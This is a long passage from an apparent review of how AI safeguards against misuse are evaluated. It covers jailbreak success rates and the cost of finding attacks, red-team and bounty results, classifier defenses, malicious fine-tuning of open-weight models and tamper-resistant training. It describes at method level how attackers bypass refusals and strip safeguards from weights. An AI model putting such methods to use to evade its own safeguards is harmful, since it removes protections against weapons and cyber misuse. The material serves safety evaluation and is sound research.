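| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Safeguards after a jailbreak that takes one day to use | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.48 |

The safeguards remove most of the added risk because eight of the ten people quit before day 60. If the developer's limit is 0.1 successes per year, it can release the assistant. The last row shows how quickly that conclusion can change once somebody finds and shares an easy way to bypass the safeguards.

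For this reason, the developer in the example commits to releasing the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the limit, continuing to test the safeguards while the assistant is in use, and correcting any dangerous deployment within a month, by restricting access if nothing else works. In one simulation, attackers still needed time to finish their attempts after a universal jailbreak appeared, so risk took three months to cross the limit, and a response within a month would have been fast enough.

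Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It suits slow harms that require many answers. If a few answers are enough, or an attack takes only days, a month is too long. The argument also includes the claim that nobody outside the company is likely to remove the safeguards, and a developer that publishes its weights cannot make that claim.

### Success rate, expert time and cost

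Evaluators mostly report one of three numbers. The attack success rate is the easiest to calculate and to average across models, but it doesn't measure how hard the attack was to find. It also depends on what counts as success. Some studies count any response that isn't a refusal, while others count only answers that achieve the harmful aim. Partly for this reason, a benchmark team at MLCommons, a consortium that publishes tests of AI systems, could not reproduce some published success rates.

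The time experts need to discover an attack measures the difficulty directly, but it depends on who the experts are, and a figure often comes from very few people. Someone who copies a published jailbreak needs almost none of that time, so a long discovery time protects the public only if the developer can find and fix the vulnerability before the attack spreads.

Evaluators can run the same automated search against every system and compare the costs in dollars. However, this measure leaves out the skill and labor that went into building the search tools, and it varies with the price of the service. If a provider halved its prices, its model would look half as expensive to break, even though its safeguards hadn't changed.

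### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The time this took varied widely. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on requests about biological misuse in one leading model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

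The first attack used an already public weakness and worked on 98% of requests. The second was new and complex, and worked on 89%. Comparing the models by success rate alone would have shown a nine-point difference and missed a roughly fortyfold difference in effort.

Seven hours is about one working day for a specialist. The institute expects a novice to need far longer to develop a similar attack, so the second model may be well protected against the novices in the example safety case. It is much less protected against a professional team or a novice who obtains a finished attack.

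The differences between companies and subjects were also large. Two recent models from different providers differed more than tenfold in the expert time needed for the same kind of misuse. On one model, a jailbreak took five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for another kind of request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one. Protection could be uneven even within one category of misuse, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. A single robustness figure for a model can therefore leave out how weak its protection is in particular subjects.

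The institute attributes most of this variation to how much work a company puts into building and testing its defenses. Making models more capable has not been enough to protect them from attacks. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (*R*² = 0.097).

The institute argues that the effort needed to break a system matters even if every system breaks in the end, because safeguards give society time to prepare. Building a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so versions without good protection will eventually exist. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems delay the point at which misuse becomes easy.

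### FAR.AI's price of a jailbreak

In July 2026 the nonprofit research organization FAR.AI published *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which ranks four closed-weight models by what it costs to break them. The team built its attacks from 67 reusable techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. It made 1,000 attacks by combining techniques at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

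They tested the attacks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a single domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and then on 24 others, and stopped testing it in a domain if it failed on more than half of the requests in either round.

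An answer counted as a success only if all three automated graders accepted it. One checked whether the answer complied, one whether it was relevant, and one whether it contained enough of the expected harmful content. When Timm and colleagues compared the graders with human reviewers on 600 answers, the graders missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly accepted 2.3% of failures. The counts below are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

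| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

In the technical report, finding an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in at least one domain cost $58 on average. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. The report does not support this, since neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on that model. The random search found none for biology on Gemini 3.1 Pro either, which fits the UK institute's finding that biology is among the best-defended subjects.

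The averages also understate the cost for someone who needs only one jailbreak, because they count ten variations on a single trick as ten jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues' second estimate discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that an attack works reliably. In the domains where they found jailbreaks, this estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Changing the assumptions moved these amounts several-fold but never changed the models' ranking, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

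FAR.AI also turned its test into a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to resist the known and easily found versions of these attacks. Failing shows that the developer has not adopted defenses that its competitors have described publicly and already use. The standard leaves out whole classes of attack, so passing does not show that a model is secure. FAR.AI argues in its announcement that one weak model endangers everyone, because attackers can try another service when one refuses them.

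The test covered only static attacks, which are fixed in advance, not ones that probe a system repeatedly and adapt to its responses. It used ordinary text exchanges and no agents. The graders did not check whether harmful answers were correct. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

### What a failed search shows

The UK institute broke every system it tested, while FAR.AI could not break two of its four. The institute's experts could spend hours on one system and invent an attack for it, but FAR.AI ran a list of attacks that it had not tailored to any model. The institute's seven-hour jailbreak was new, so a list of known techniques could easily have missed it. FAR.AI also tested newer models. The results are compatible if the best systems now resist common attacks but skilled people can still break them with sustained effort. Timm and colleagues themselves describe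 the strongest safeguards as "still imperfect".

A search that finds no successful attack can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, this falls to 5% when *p* is 0.0099. An evaluator who sees 300 failures in a row can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 1%. The 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

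If the true success rate were at the 1% limit, another person making 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks give a tighter limit, about 0.3% of the pool they were drawn from. But that pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 of them could still work.

The figure of more than $14,000 comes from the same reasoning. Timm and colleagues found no attack that worked, so they calculated the cost as if about three of their attempts had succeeded, which is the highest number plausible given that result. The figure is an expected cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less.

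The limit applies only to attacks like those the evaluators tried. In FAR.AI's results for Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal in some domain, compared with 77% of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. A limit calculated from random attacks would have badly underestimated what one experienced person could do with the same techniques. The attempts may also not be independent. If three hundred variations on one idea all fail for the same reason, they provide little more evidence than a single attempt.

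### Measuring what the attack adds

A harmful answer during a jailbreak test doesn't prove that the jailbreak caused it, because the model might have given the same answer to a plain request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) therefore tested each request both in its original form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. They sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories, and graded both sets of answers by the same standard. The resilience gap is the share of safe answers to the original requests minus the share under attack.

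Jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers across all models from 11.08% with plain requests to 18.65%. The largest increases came in categories where the models had looked safest, so a test that used only plain requests would have been most misleading there. Unsafe answers about violent crime rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, and those about weapons capable of mass harm from 3.65% to 17.85%.

The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The results do not show whether these models recognized the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave disguised answers that the graders could not read.

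There are two further reasons to be cautious about the absolute rates. Maple and colleagues picked requests that at least two of 12 trial models had answered unsafely, so the rates do not describe harmful requests in general. The automated graders were also unreliable: on a set of answers labeled by people, they missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers across the whole benchmark, because otherwise they would have reported at least 37.9% of all answers as unsafe, which is more than they did. The labeled answers were presumably harder to grade than most. The true rates remain uncertain, and differences of a few points between models or categories may mean little.

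The benchmark covers an attacker who sends one text message and sees one reply. It excludes longer conversations, images, agents that use tools, attacks during training, changes to the weights and access to a model's internal activations. The first eight models tested were open-weight and lacked the filters and account checks of a commercial service. Maple and colleagues expect models with these protections to do better, and the same method could test them.

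Prompt injection has its own benchmarks, in which evaluators give an agent an ordinary task in a simulated environment, plant hostile instructions in material it will read, and observe what it does. AgentDojo, for example, tests both attacks and defenses for agents that use tools. WASP tests agents that browse the web, and it measures separately how often the planted text diverts the agent from the user's task and how often the agent completes the attacker's task. An agent that is easily diverted may still fail at the attacker's task, so the first figure alone can exaggerate the danger.

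### Filters that read the whole exchange

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how developers use red-team results to improve a layered defense. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which had one filter on the user's input and another on the model's output. Anthropic wrote a constitution, a set of rules on which content to allow or block, and used it to generate training examples for the filters.

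This version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026), who developed its successor. Further red-teaming also showed that, because each filter examined only one side of the conversation, attackers could exploit the design by making each side look harmless by itself.

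The researchers therefore replaced the pair with a single filter that evaluates the answer together with the request. To compare the two designs, they asked red-teamers to find jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one.

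That is about half as many per query, but the numbers are small. If the two designs were equally strong, chance would produce a difference at least this large in the new design's favor about a quarter of the time. The time needed to find a jailbreak for all eight questions also suggests an improvement, but again from few cases. Red-teamers reported that four such jailbreaks against the old design took an average of 27 hours, and the only one against the new design took 100 hours.

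Reading the whole exchange with a large filter took about 50% more computing power than the old pair of filters, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first stage that needs less. It screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the more accurate filter. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself. In the final version, this stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the activations that the model already produces, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate filter. The whole system needs less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single large filter.

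The final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges in a trial that ran on live traffic without affecting users. That would be 500 refusals per million exchanges, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate. Some of the flagged exchanges were presumably harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals should be lower. The trial covered only one group of topics, and a service that also filters cybersecurity requests will interrupt more users.

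Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final version, and none found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. This is strong evidence that the system resisted the people who took part, but it doesn't rule out jailbreaks that get answers to six or seven. Participants in Anthropic's bounty program also failed, by the same measure, to break an earlier two-stage version without probes. Experts outside the program then broke it with considerable effort and automated tools.

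### Testing after release

Red-team results go out of date because attackers learn and providers change their filters. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of an example safety case, describes how continuous testing or a bounty program gives the developer an ongoing signal of risk. A bounty program pays outsiders to report jailbreaks, which brings in many more people than a company could hire.

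The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper goes further. It lets its red team spend months looking for attacks and use anything that attackers could find online. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to what a novice might pay, and every 24 hours it retrains the assistant and its filters on the attacks it has discovered.

Programs like this depend on researchers being able to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers currently have no safe and reliable way to do so, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A jailbreak may then keep working because nobody told the company that could fix it.

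Tests can also easily cover less of the system than the argument for this approach requires. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from GovAI, an AI policy research organization, finds that current evaluations concentrate on model-level safeguards and leave out parts of the system such as access controls and monitoring after release. There is also no agreed way to judge whether a set of safeguards is effective. GovAI recommends that developers report separately on each major way they offer a model, because its safeguards may differ between platforms or customers. It also recommends reporting results on shared benchmarks, including how often safeguards block harmless requests.

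These recommendations make most sense for a service that one company controls. For an open-weight model, jailbreak tests still show how the published version responds to disguised requests, but a person who has the weights can change the model instead of searching for a jailbreak.

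## The case for removing the safeguards and measuring what remains

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it until it stops refusing. The released model's refusal rate and the time an expert needs to jailbreak it are therefore poor measures of what that person can do with it. Some evaluators instead remove the safeguards themselves and measure how much the altered model could help with, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

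OpenAI used this approach before it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of other open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the models refused unsafe prompts. They consider these refusal rates useful, but object that the rates describe only the released version. UK AISI objects similarly to all input-output testing, in which evaluators send a model text and read its replies. It recommends giving auditors full access to the model so that they can measure its capabilities after adversarial fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues call testing after such fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing the weights of a frontier model.

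The argument also changes what a developer should compare with its danger limit. For a closed-weight model, Tse and colleagues would assess the system as the provider runs it, with its standing instructions, refusal training and monitoring. For an open-weight model, they would assess the most a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights. A capability that is acceptable in a hosted service might therefore be too dangerous in a model that people can download.

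A developer has reason to include fine-tuning in its tests even though most people who might misuse a model don't know how to train one, because those people can download a version that someone else has altered.

### Helpful-only models

The simplest tool for this kind of test is a helpful-only model, a version that its developer has trained or altered not to refuse. Evaluators use it to tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to do a task, because if the helpful-only version fails, refusal is not the reason.

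Developers of closed-weight models make these versions too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the nonprofit tested several versions of OpenAI's latest flagship model before its public release on November 17, 2026. The versions shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. One, which OpenAI did not release, had no biological safeguards in the model or around it. Another kept its refusal training, but OpenAI had switched off the system-level filters. The rest had all the safeguards customers would encounter.

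The most important finding came from the version without filters, which rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. Early versions of previous models had refused more often when SecureBio tested them in the same way. The fully protected versions refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test, even without the filters.

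For an open-weight model, the version without safeguards is the most important one to test, because other people can remove the safeguards themselves. But it may not be the worst case, since an attacker can also teach the model new skills. Malicious fine-tuning tests the effect of both changes. Evaluators train the model as a capable attacker would, then measure what it can do.

### The attacker in the gpt-oss study

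Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect training data on harmful subjects, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in dollars. This attacker could train gpt-oss much further but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The attacker's budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The attacker could therefore spend roughly as much on computing as that run would have cost, although the estimate leaves out staff, data and failed experiments.

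The study used a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two models, and covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues left this out because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that respect and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

They trained the model in two ways. One was anti-refusal training, which rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The resulting "helpful-only" version refused almost none of these requests and did about as well as the original on general tests of knowledge.

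The researchers used capability training to try to make the model better at dangerous work. For biology, they gave it further reinforcement learning on relevant tasks and trained it to use a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises, with access to a command line and a browser. They note that training a model for ordinary science or security work could also add dangerous skills by accident.

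### The biology results

OpenAI mainly used four biology tests. Most of the questions were harmless in themselves but covered steps that might hold back someone trying to make a biological weapon. In two of the tests, models had to find mistakes in protocols (step-by-step laboratory procedures). Another tested tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up by working in a field.

The main comparison was with a helpful-only version of o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model. This stood in for what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. Wallace and colleagues also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

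| Test | Expert level | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Above the first, not the second | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
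| ProtocolQA: errors in published protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is not reliable. In the model card, which covers the version OpenAI released, o3 came first on that test.

The researchers attribute most of the improvement in biology to the anti-refusal training and the browser, so an attacker with much less than a seven-figure budget might get a large part of the gain. Using extra computing at run time, by having several copies of the model answer each question separately and taking the most common answer, did not improve scores.

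SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio's wider assessment, which included manual red-teaming, found the fine-tuned model less reliable and less thorough than o3. SecureBio had finished before Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, so OpenAI ran the comparisons with those models itself.

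### The cybersecurity results

In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The first test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a program or crack a code to find hidden text. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of the training data and counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but within the margin of error, and three points below o3. The second test used five small simulated networks, in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete attack. No model succeeded without help.

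Wallace and colleagues explain why the methods that worked in biology failed here. The original model had never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had nothing to remove. The browser also helped little, since the fine-tuned model did not try it in 74% of cases and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such tasks before release.

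The researchers also considered an attacker who simply keeps trying. They modeled the share of challenges solved after *k* attempts as:

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures and add less. They estimated from their scores that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of public code could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

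### From the results to the release

OpenAI's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a danger level called High. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had decided that o3 was below this level but treated ChatGPT agent, another closed-weight product, as High.

OpenAI asked whether malicious fine-tuning could bring gpt-oss up to High. The fine-tuned model was mostly behind o3, which was itself below High. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI also asked whether the release would noticeably advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well, and OpenAI went ahead with the release.

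Wallace and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each new open-weight model only with existing ones, a series of small steps could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking significant. They therefore want developers to assess a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds.

The comparison with o3 avoids that problem, but its value depends on where OpenAI set the threshold for High. The research organization METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers, was not satisfied with the company's explanation. OpenAI told METR that "internal pre-registered thresholds" existed for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not whether o3 was safely below High.

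METR also notes that earlier tests had shown o3 close to High and above the expert level on three of the four biology tests OpenAI then used, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for rating these models below High therefore depended on their trouble finding errors in laboratory protocols. The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA because it captures real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that dropping it would leave a major gap, and added TroubleshootingBench, on which the models also fell short of experts.

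The review had some influence. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its own count, OpenAI carried out five of the urgent ones and part of the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for High. For example, OpenAI added training data on faulty protocols, which made the attack stronger, and separately reported the model's results after anti-refusal training alone. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's statement before publication. METR was also limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

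### Limits of the gpt-oss result

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but tested the rival open-weight models as released. It used jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals but did not train them for biology, and in its own tests it ran them without a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates how dangerous the rivals could be.

Fine-tuning only gpt-oss makes it look more advanced relative to its rivals than it would otherwise, which works against the company's conclusion. If a rival already matches the fine-tuned gpt-oss without the same training, it would probably do better with that training, and the release of gpt-oss would add even less. The exception would be if gpt-oss were unusually easy to fine-tune, which the researchers say they did not measure. The study also gives a worst case for only one model, so it can't show how dangerous open-weight models as a group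 were in 2025.

The skill of the evaluators is a more serious limit. Tse and colleagues describe tampering tests as giving a tighter upper bound on worst-case behavior than ordinary tests do. Strictly, a fine-tuned score shows what one team managed to get out of the model, and a better team might get more. OpenAI was a strong choice for the role, since few attackers could match its training methods. But the researchers list several things that might have raised the scores:

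- larger and more varied training data, including examples of previously unknown software flaws
- better supporting software, for instance to divide a long task among several copies of the model
- further pre-training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out

An attacker also has more time than OpenAI did, because the weights stay public while training methods improve. Some people could exceed the assumed budget without meaning any harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and publishes the result. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this case.

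Finally, the comparison models date from mid-2025. This matters less each month for gpt-oss itself, because attackers can now download more capable models, but it matters a great deal for anyone who repeats the study. o3 is now well behind the frontier, so a new open-weight model that scored above it could be anywhere from slightly to extremely dangerous. The cybersecurity tests are also dated. No model could complete one of OpenAI's small simulated networks unaided in August 2025, but in July 2026 Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in The Last Ones once. A developer who repeats the study needs harder tests and newer baselines, and should not expect cyber training to make as little difference as it did for gpt-oss.

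### The Safety Gap Toolkit

Few developers can afford a test like OpenAI's. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) offers a cheaper one that runs on a single powerful server for models of up to about 300 billion weights. The researchers test a model, remove its safeguards and test it again. They don't try to teach it anything dangerous, so their test corresponds to OpenAI's anti-refusal training without the capability training that followed.

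The ideal test would put realistic, high-risk questions to the model and compare its replies with expert answers. The researchers know of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They use two substitutes:

- **Accuracy** is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The software also looks only at which of the four options the model rates as most likely, which gives an answer even if the model would have refused.
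- **Compliance rate** is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers generated 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and published them without answers. The StrongREJECT grader decides whether each reply complies.

They multiply the two to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between the results before and after removal:

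safety gap = (accuracy after × compliance after) − (accuracy before × compliance before)

To use invented numbers, suppose a model gets 70% of the multiple-choice questions right and answers 5% of the harmful requests. After its safeguards are removed, it gets 68% of the questions right and answers 95% of the requests.

| | Accuracy | Compliance rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in place | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
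| Safeguards removed | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.646 |
| Safety gap | | | 0.611 |

The product rises about eighteenfold, even though a slight fall in the model's accuracy lowers it by 0.019. The original model already had nearly all of the dangerous capability, but its refusals limited access to it.

### Larger models have larger gaps

Dombrowski and colleagues tested ten models from two open-weight families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, ranging from 500 million to 405 billion weights. They removed safeguards by fine-tuning on harmful examples and by editing the weights directly. They also fine-tuned on harmless examples to see what a user might do by accident. The largest model was too big for some of these methods.

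Among the Llama-3 models, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from around 55% to around 85%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but greatly increased compliance. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful biology requests, while models without safeguards answered up to 95%.

The safety gap therefore grew with model size in both families. With safeguards in place, the product stayed below 0.05 for all the Llama-3 models except Llama-3.3-70B, which answered more harmful requests even before its safeguards were removed. A developer who tested only the released versions would have seen no clear increase in danger with size, because refusals hid the growth in knowledge. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should estimate the gap before training begins, when they can still change the model's size or spend more on safety.

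The evidence comes from only two families, and neither had safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. The gap could be smaller for models that do.

### What multiplying the two numbers assumes

The figure that matters is the share of dangerous requests the model answers correctly, which equals its compliance rate multiplied by its accuracy when it complies. The toolkit replaces that accuracy with accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. This is reasonable only if the model answers open-ended requests for dangerous help about as accurately as it picks the right option from four.

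A model may well give worse answers once its safeguards are removed, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure would then overestimate the danger. In their results, fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to simple open questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy. Direct edits to the weights left both about the same. The measure would therefore give similar scores to a damaged model and an undamaged one.

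Guessing also raises the scores. A model choosing at random would pick the right option a quarter of the time, so if it answered 95% of harmful requests, the product of its accuracy and its response rate would be about 0.24. Correcting for guesses turns an accuracy of 55% into 0.40 and an accuracy of 85% into 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance. The largest Llama-3 model then scores about twice as high as the smallest, compared with about one and a half times as high before the correction. The correction lowers the estimate of danger for every model but makes the growth with size steeper.

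The formula also makes accuracy and compliance interchangeable. A model with 90% accuracy that answers half of all harmful requests scores 0.45, and so does one with 50% accuracy that answers 90%. The first is probably more dangerous in the hands of someone with a private copy, because refusals are easier to get around than missing knowledge. If a model had a 5% chance of answering a request on each independent attempt, 20 attempts would produce at least one answer 64% of the time. Most refusals are more consistent than that, but rewording the request can also help. Retrying, rewording and similar methods won't supply knowledge the model lacks.

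The product also understates how much accuracy matters for long tasks. If an attack takes ten steps and the model must get every one right, it succeeds about 3% of the time at 70% accuracy per step and about 20% of the time at 85%. This increase in accuracy raises the product by only about a fifth but makes success about seven times as likely.

For these reasons, the product is better for comparing versions of one model than for estimating risk. It also leaves out how much work the removal took. Two models could have the same gap even if removing the safeguards took an afternoon for one and weeks for the other.

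### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, used a similar test for Inkling, a more recent open-weight release. According to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026), the model accepts text, images and sound, and was released on July 15, 2026, under a permissive license. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three kinds of testing for Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests across a wide range of harms, gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case capabilities.

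The company's own tests measured the models' knowledge of dangerous subjects and their ability to apply it in realistic settings. Among the outside testers, FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. The others examined general misuse, conversations with vulnerable users, and signs that the model might escape human control. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, says the tests included versions with suppressed refusals, to estimate what Inkling could do without its safeguards. Inkling's assessment therefore combined refusal tests, red-teaming and tests without safeguards.

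Thinking Machines Lab relied on a narrower comparison than OpenAI. Because the Inkling models were not among the most capable at the frontier, it mainly asked whether they would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. OpenAI had asked the same question about gpt-oss, but had also compared it with a closed model and a fixed danger level. Without a fixed level, the comparison is open to Wallace and colleagues' worry that many small steps could add up. Thinking Machines Lab itself says that showing a model doesn't advance the dangerous frontier is not enough. It also considered whether Inkling's range of inputs, accessibility and ease of customization would make harmful capabilities easier to use, which benchmark scores would not measure.

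Z.AI instead began by letting selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, citing risks of misuse. It then widened access through its own service and published the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, present this as an example of a staged release. Their account covers who got access and when, but it does not show whether anyone fine-tuned GLM-5.3 as an attacker would, which is a test their framework calls for.

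## The case for safeguards that survive changes to the weights

Evaluators who test a model after removing its safeguards assume that someone will remove them. Some researchers instead try to make removal harder by changing the weights so that fine-tuning does not easily restore dangerous answers or knowledge. Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to want this, because safeguards built into the weights come with every copy of the model, while filters and account bans do not.

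The aim is to make removing the safeguards take more resources than most attackers have, though nobody expects this protection to withstand unlimited effort. There is also a limit to how much protection a developer needs. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker will spend much less computing power than the model's pre-training took, because anyone with that much could train their own model without safeguards.

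Developers have tried two main ways to build in this kind of protection. One is to train a finished model against simulated attacks. The other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), trains a model in two nested loops. The developer attacks a copy of the model in the inner loop, then adjusts the original in the outer loop so that the same attack would have achieved less.

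In the inner loop, a simulated attacker copies the weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text. In its simplest form, each step changes the copy's weights φ like this, starting from φ = θ:

new φ = φ − α∇*A*(φ)

*A* measures how badly the copy predicts the hazardous text, and α sets the step size. ∇*A* is the direction in which *A* rises fastest, so moving the opposite way improves the predictions. After 64 steps the attacker has a new set of weights, attack(θ).

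In the outer loop, the developer looks for original weights that minimize:

*w*₁ × mean[*S*(attack(θ))] + *w*₂ × *K*(θ)

*S* is low when the attacked copy is still safe, and the mean is over different kinds of simulated attack. *K* is low when the original model is still useful, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the balance between the two aims. Without *K*, the developer could get perfect safety by filling the weights with noise. For harmless text *x*, it is:

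*K*(θ) = mean[*P*(θ, *x*) + ‖*h*(θ, *x*) − *h*(θ₀, *x*)‖²]

*P* is the model's error in predicting the text, *h* is its internal activations, and θ₀ is the weights it had when this stage of training began. The second term therefore penalizes the model for processing harmless text differently than it did then.

The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, for example one that scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. This safeguard does not need to survive fine-tuning.
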